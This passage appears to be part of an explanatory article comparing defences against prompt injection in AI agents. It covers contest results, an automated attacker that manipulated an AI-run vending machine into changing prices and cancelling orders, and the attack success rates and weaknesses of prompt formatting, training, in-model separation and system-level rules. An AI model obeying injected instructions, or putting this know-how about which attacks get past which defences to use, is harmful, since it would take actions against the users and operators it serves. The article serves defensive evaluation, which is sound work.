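Companies and governments now collaborate on public contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the findings of a large contest on indirect injection, with co-authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes that test AI. OpenAI later used a replica of the contest's arena to test its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on unfamiliar scenarios. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. It also manipulated an AI-run vending machine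 in OpenAI's office into changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders. In 2025, people working together had beaten the automated search, but GPT-Red's results suggest that a test relying only on people may now miss attacks that a strong automated attacker would find. Outside developers can't use GPT-Red for their own tests.

Google has published less information that developers can use. VentureBeat found no absolute success rates in Google's model card for Gemini 3. Outside tests provide some of the missing data, but Nasr and colleagues tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

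Both other companies have also released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out the same month and has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers choosing a model should start with those cards and check the attempts and safeguards behind each figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that such rates count successes in a test environment and don't give the probability of a real breach. They also don't account for the limits the developer puts on the agent's tools.

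### Four kinds of defence compared

The next table compares changes to the prompt, training, in-model separation and system-level defences. Percentages are attack success rates unless the table says otherwise.

| | Prompt formatting | Training | In-model separation | System-level defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | With safe encoding, typed text can't become a control token | Nothing | An attacker's text can't change its own label | The software blocks forbidden actions even if the model is fooled, provided the rules and labels are right |
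| Evidence from adaptive attacks | 95% or more for Spotlighting and sandwiching on three of four models | 96% for Meta-SecAlign and 100% for StruQ; newer training resists much better | 1% and 10% for the design in *Heads of Security*, but over half for white-box attacks | Few tests; attacks got past extra checks on CaMeL's desktop version |
| Cost in utility | Usually small, but larger if the program deletes common characters | Small at best, with some refusals of harmless requests | Small for AIR; severe for ASIDE in an agent | Often large: agents with CaMeL completed 27% to 40% of AgentDojo tasks in three reruns |
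| Who can deploy it | Any developer, though only whoever runs the model controls token encoding | The provider, or a team with an open-weight model | A team that can modify and retrain an open-weight model | Any developer who controls the agent's tool calls |
| What remains exposed | Imitated markers and plain requests | Attacks unlike those in training | Wrong labels, and bad decisions about correctly labelled text | Wrong values in permitted actions, false answers and mistaken rules |

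Most of the percentages in the table come from different experiments, so readers can't use them to rank all four. Only a few comparisons hold the attacker and the model roughly constant. Nasr and colleagues used the same search to attack prompt defences, detectors and Meta-SecAlign, and the search beat nearly all of them. Shilov and colleagues used trained attackers to compare SecAlign's training with their own architecture, which resisted far better. This is good evidence that in-model separation works better than one older training method, but it doesn't show how the architecture would compare with the training OpenAI gave Astra, since the models, tasks and attackers were all different.

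System-level defences are even harder to compare on the same scale. An attack success rate of zero for CaMeL partly depends on which actions its rules forbid and how often the agent acts at all. With the same model, CaMeL could fail if the attacker's goal were to put a false statement in a summary. A fair comparison would test both systems against the same harmful outcomes, including those the rules permit, and count unfinished tasks.

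### The case for training

Training helps most when the task is open-ended. A developer can't list in advance every website that a research assistant should visit or every instruction that a coding agent might need to follow in a project's files. FIDES, an architectural defence, stops an agent from acting on a bill it has read, even a genuine one. A well-trained model can at least use the content and context to judge whether to act.

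Nobody has to write policies for a trained model, and every application built on it benefits from the training. A provider can also respond to new attacks for all its customers. After OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the company's rapid response systems in October 2025, Willison agreed that OpenAI's ability to monitor its whole user base was an advantage. Better training is also producing results quickly. Attacks on OpenAI's latest model in July succeeded within 15 attempts in 27.0 percent of Gray Swan's scenarios, compared with 8.5 percent for its successor in September.

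Willison's main objection is that stopping 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1 percent. Stuckey also called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Willison's objection is decisive where one successful attack would be disastrous, such as a leak of every customer's address. It is weaker where each success does little harm and staff can correct it, such as a bad summary. A shop that receives a handful of hostile emails a year could reasonably accept a low rate of successful attacks if the harm is minor and correctable.

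### The case for architecture

Architectural limits are most valuable when the model has already been fooled. If the shop's software can send email only to the customer who wrote in, no forged comment can make it email someone else. The developer can check this rule by reading a few lines of code, and new attacks don't weaken it. The rule also still holds if the developer changes the model, whereas a trained defence must be tested again with every release.

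In-model separation has only part of this advantage. It prevents attackers from forging the source of text, but the model still decides whether to follow instructions in that text, so it is closer to training than to CaMeL.

System-level limits work only if someone chooses the right ones, and even experts can misjudge which combinations are safe. Meta's diagram for the Rule of Two originally labelled an agent "safe" if it read untrusted text and could change things but had no access to sensitive systems. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison pointed out that such an agent could still do harm, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". One of Meta's security researchers replied that the rule allows changes only to systems that don't matter to the user's security. This restriction makes the rule safer, but developers must still decide which systems matter.

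Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a developer can state the harmful actions in advance. For the shop, a software rule can block refunds above a fixed amount without staff approval, and emails to third parties, because these actions are easy to state. A reply that gives a customer false information about a guarantee is harder to state in advance, so preventing it depends on the model and on someone checking its work.

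The two approaches can also work together, though their benefits don't simply multiply. Suppose hostile emails fool the model 1 percent of the time, and the software's rules stop 95 percent of the harmful actions it then attempts. If failures of the model and the rules were independent, only 0.05 percent of attacks would cause harm. But an attacker who knows the rules would aim for harmful actions that the rules permit, and the success rate for those could be close to 1 percent.
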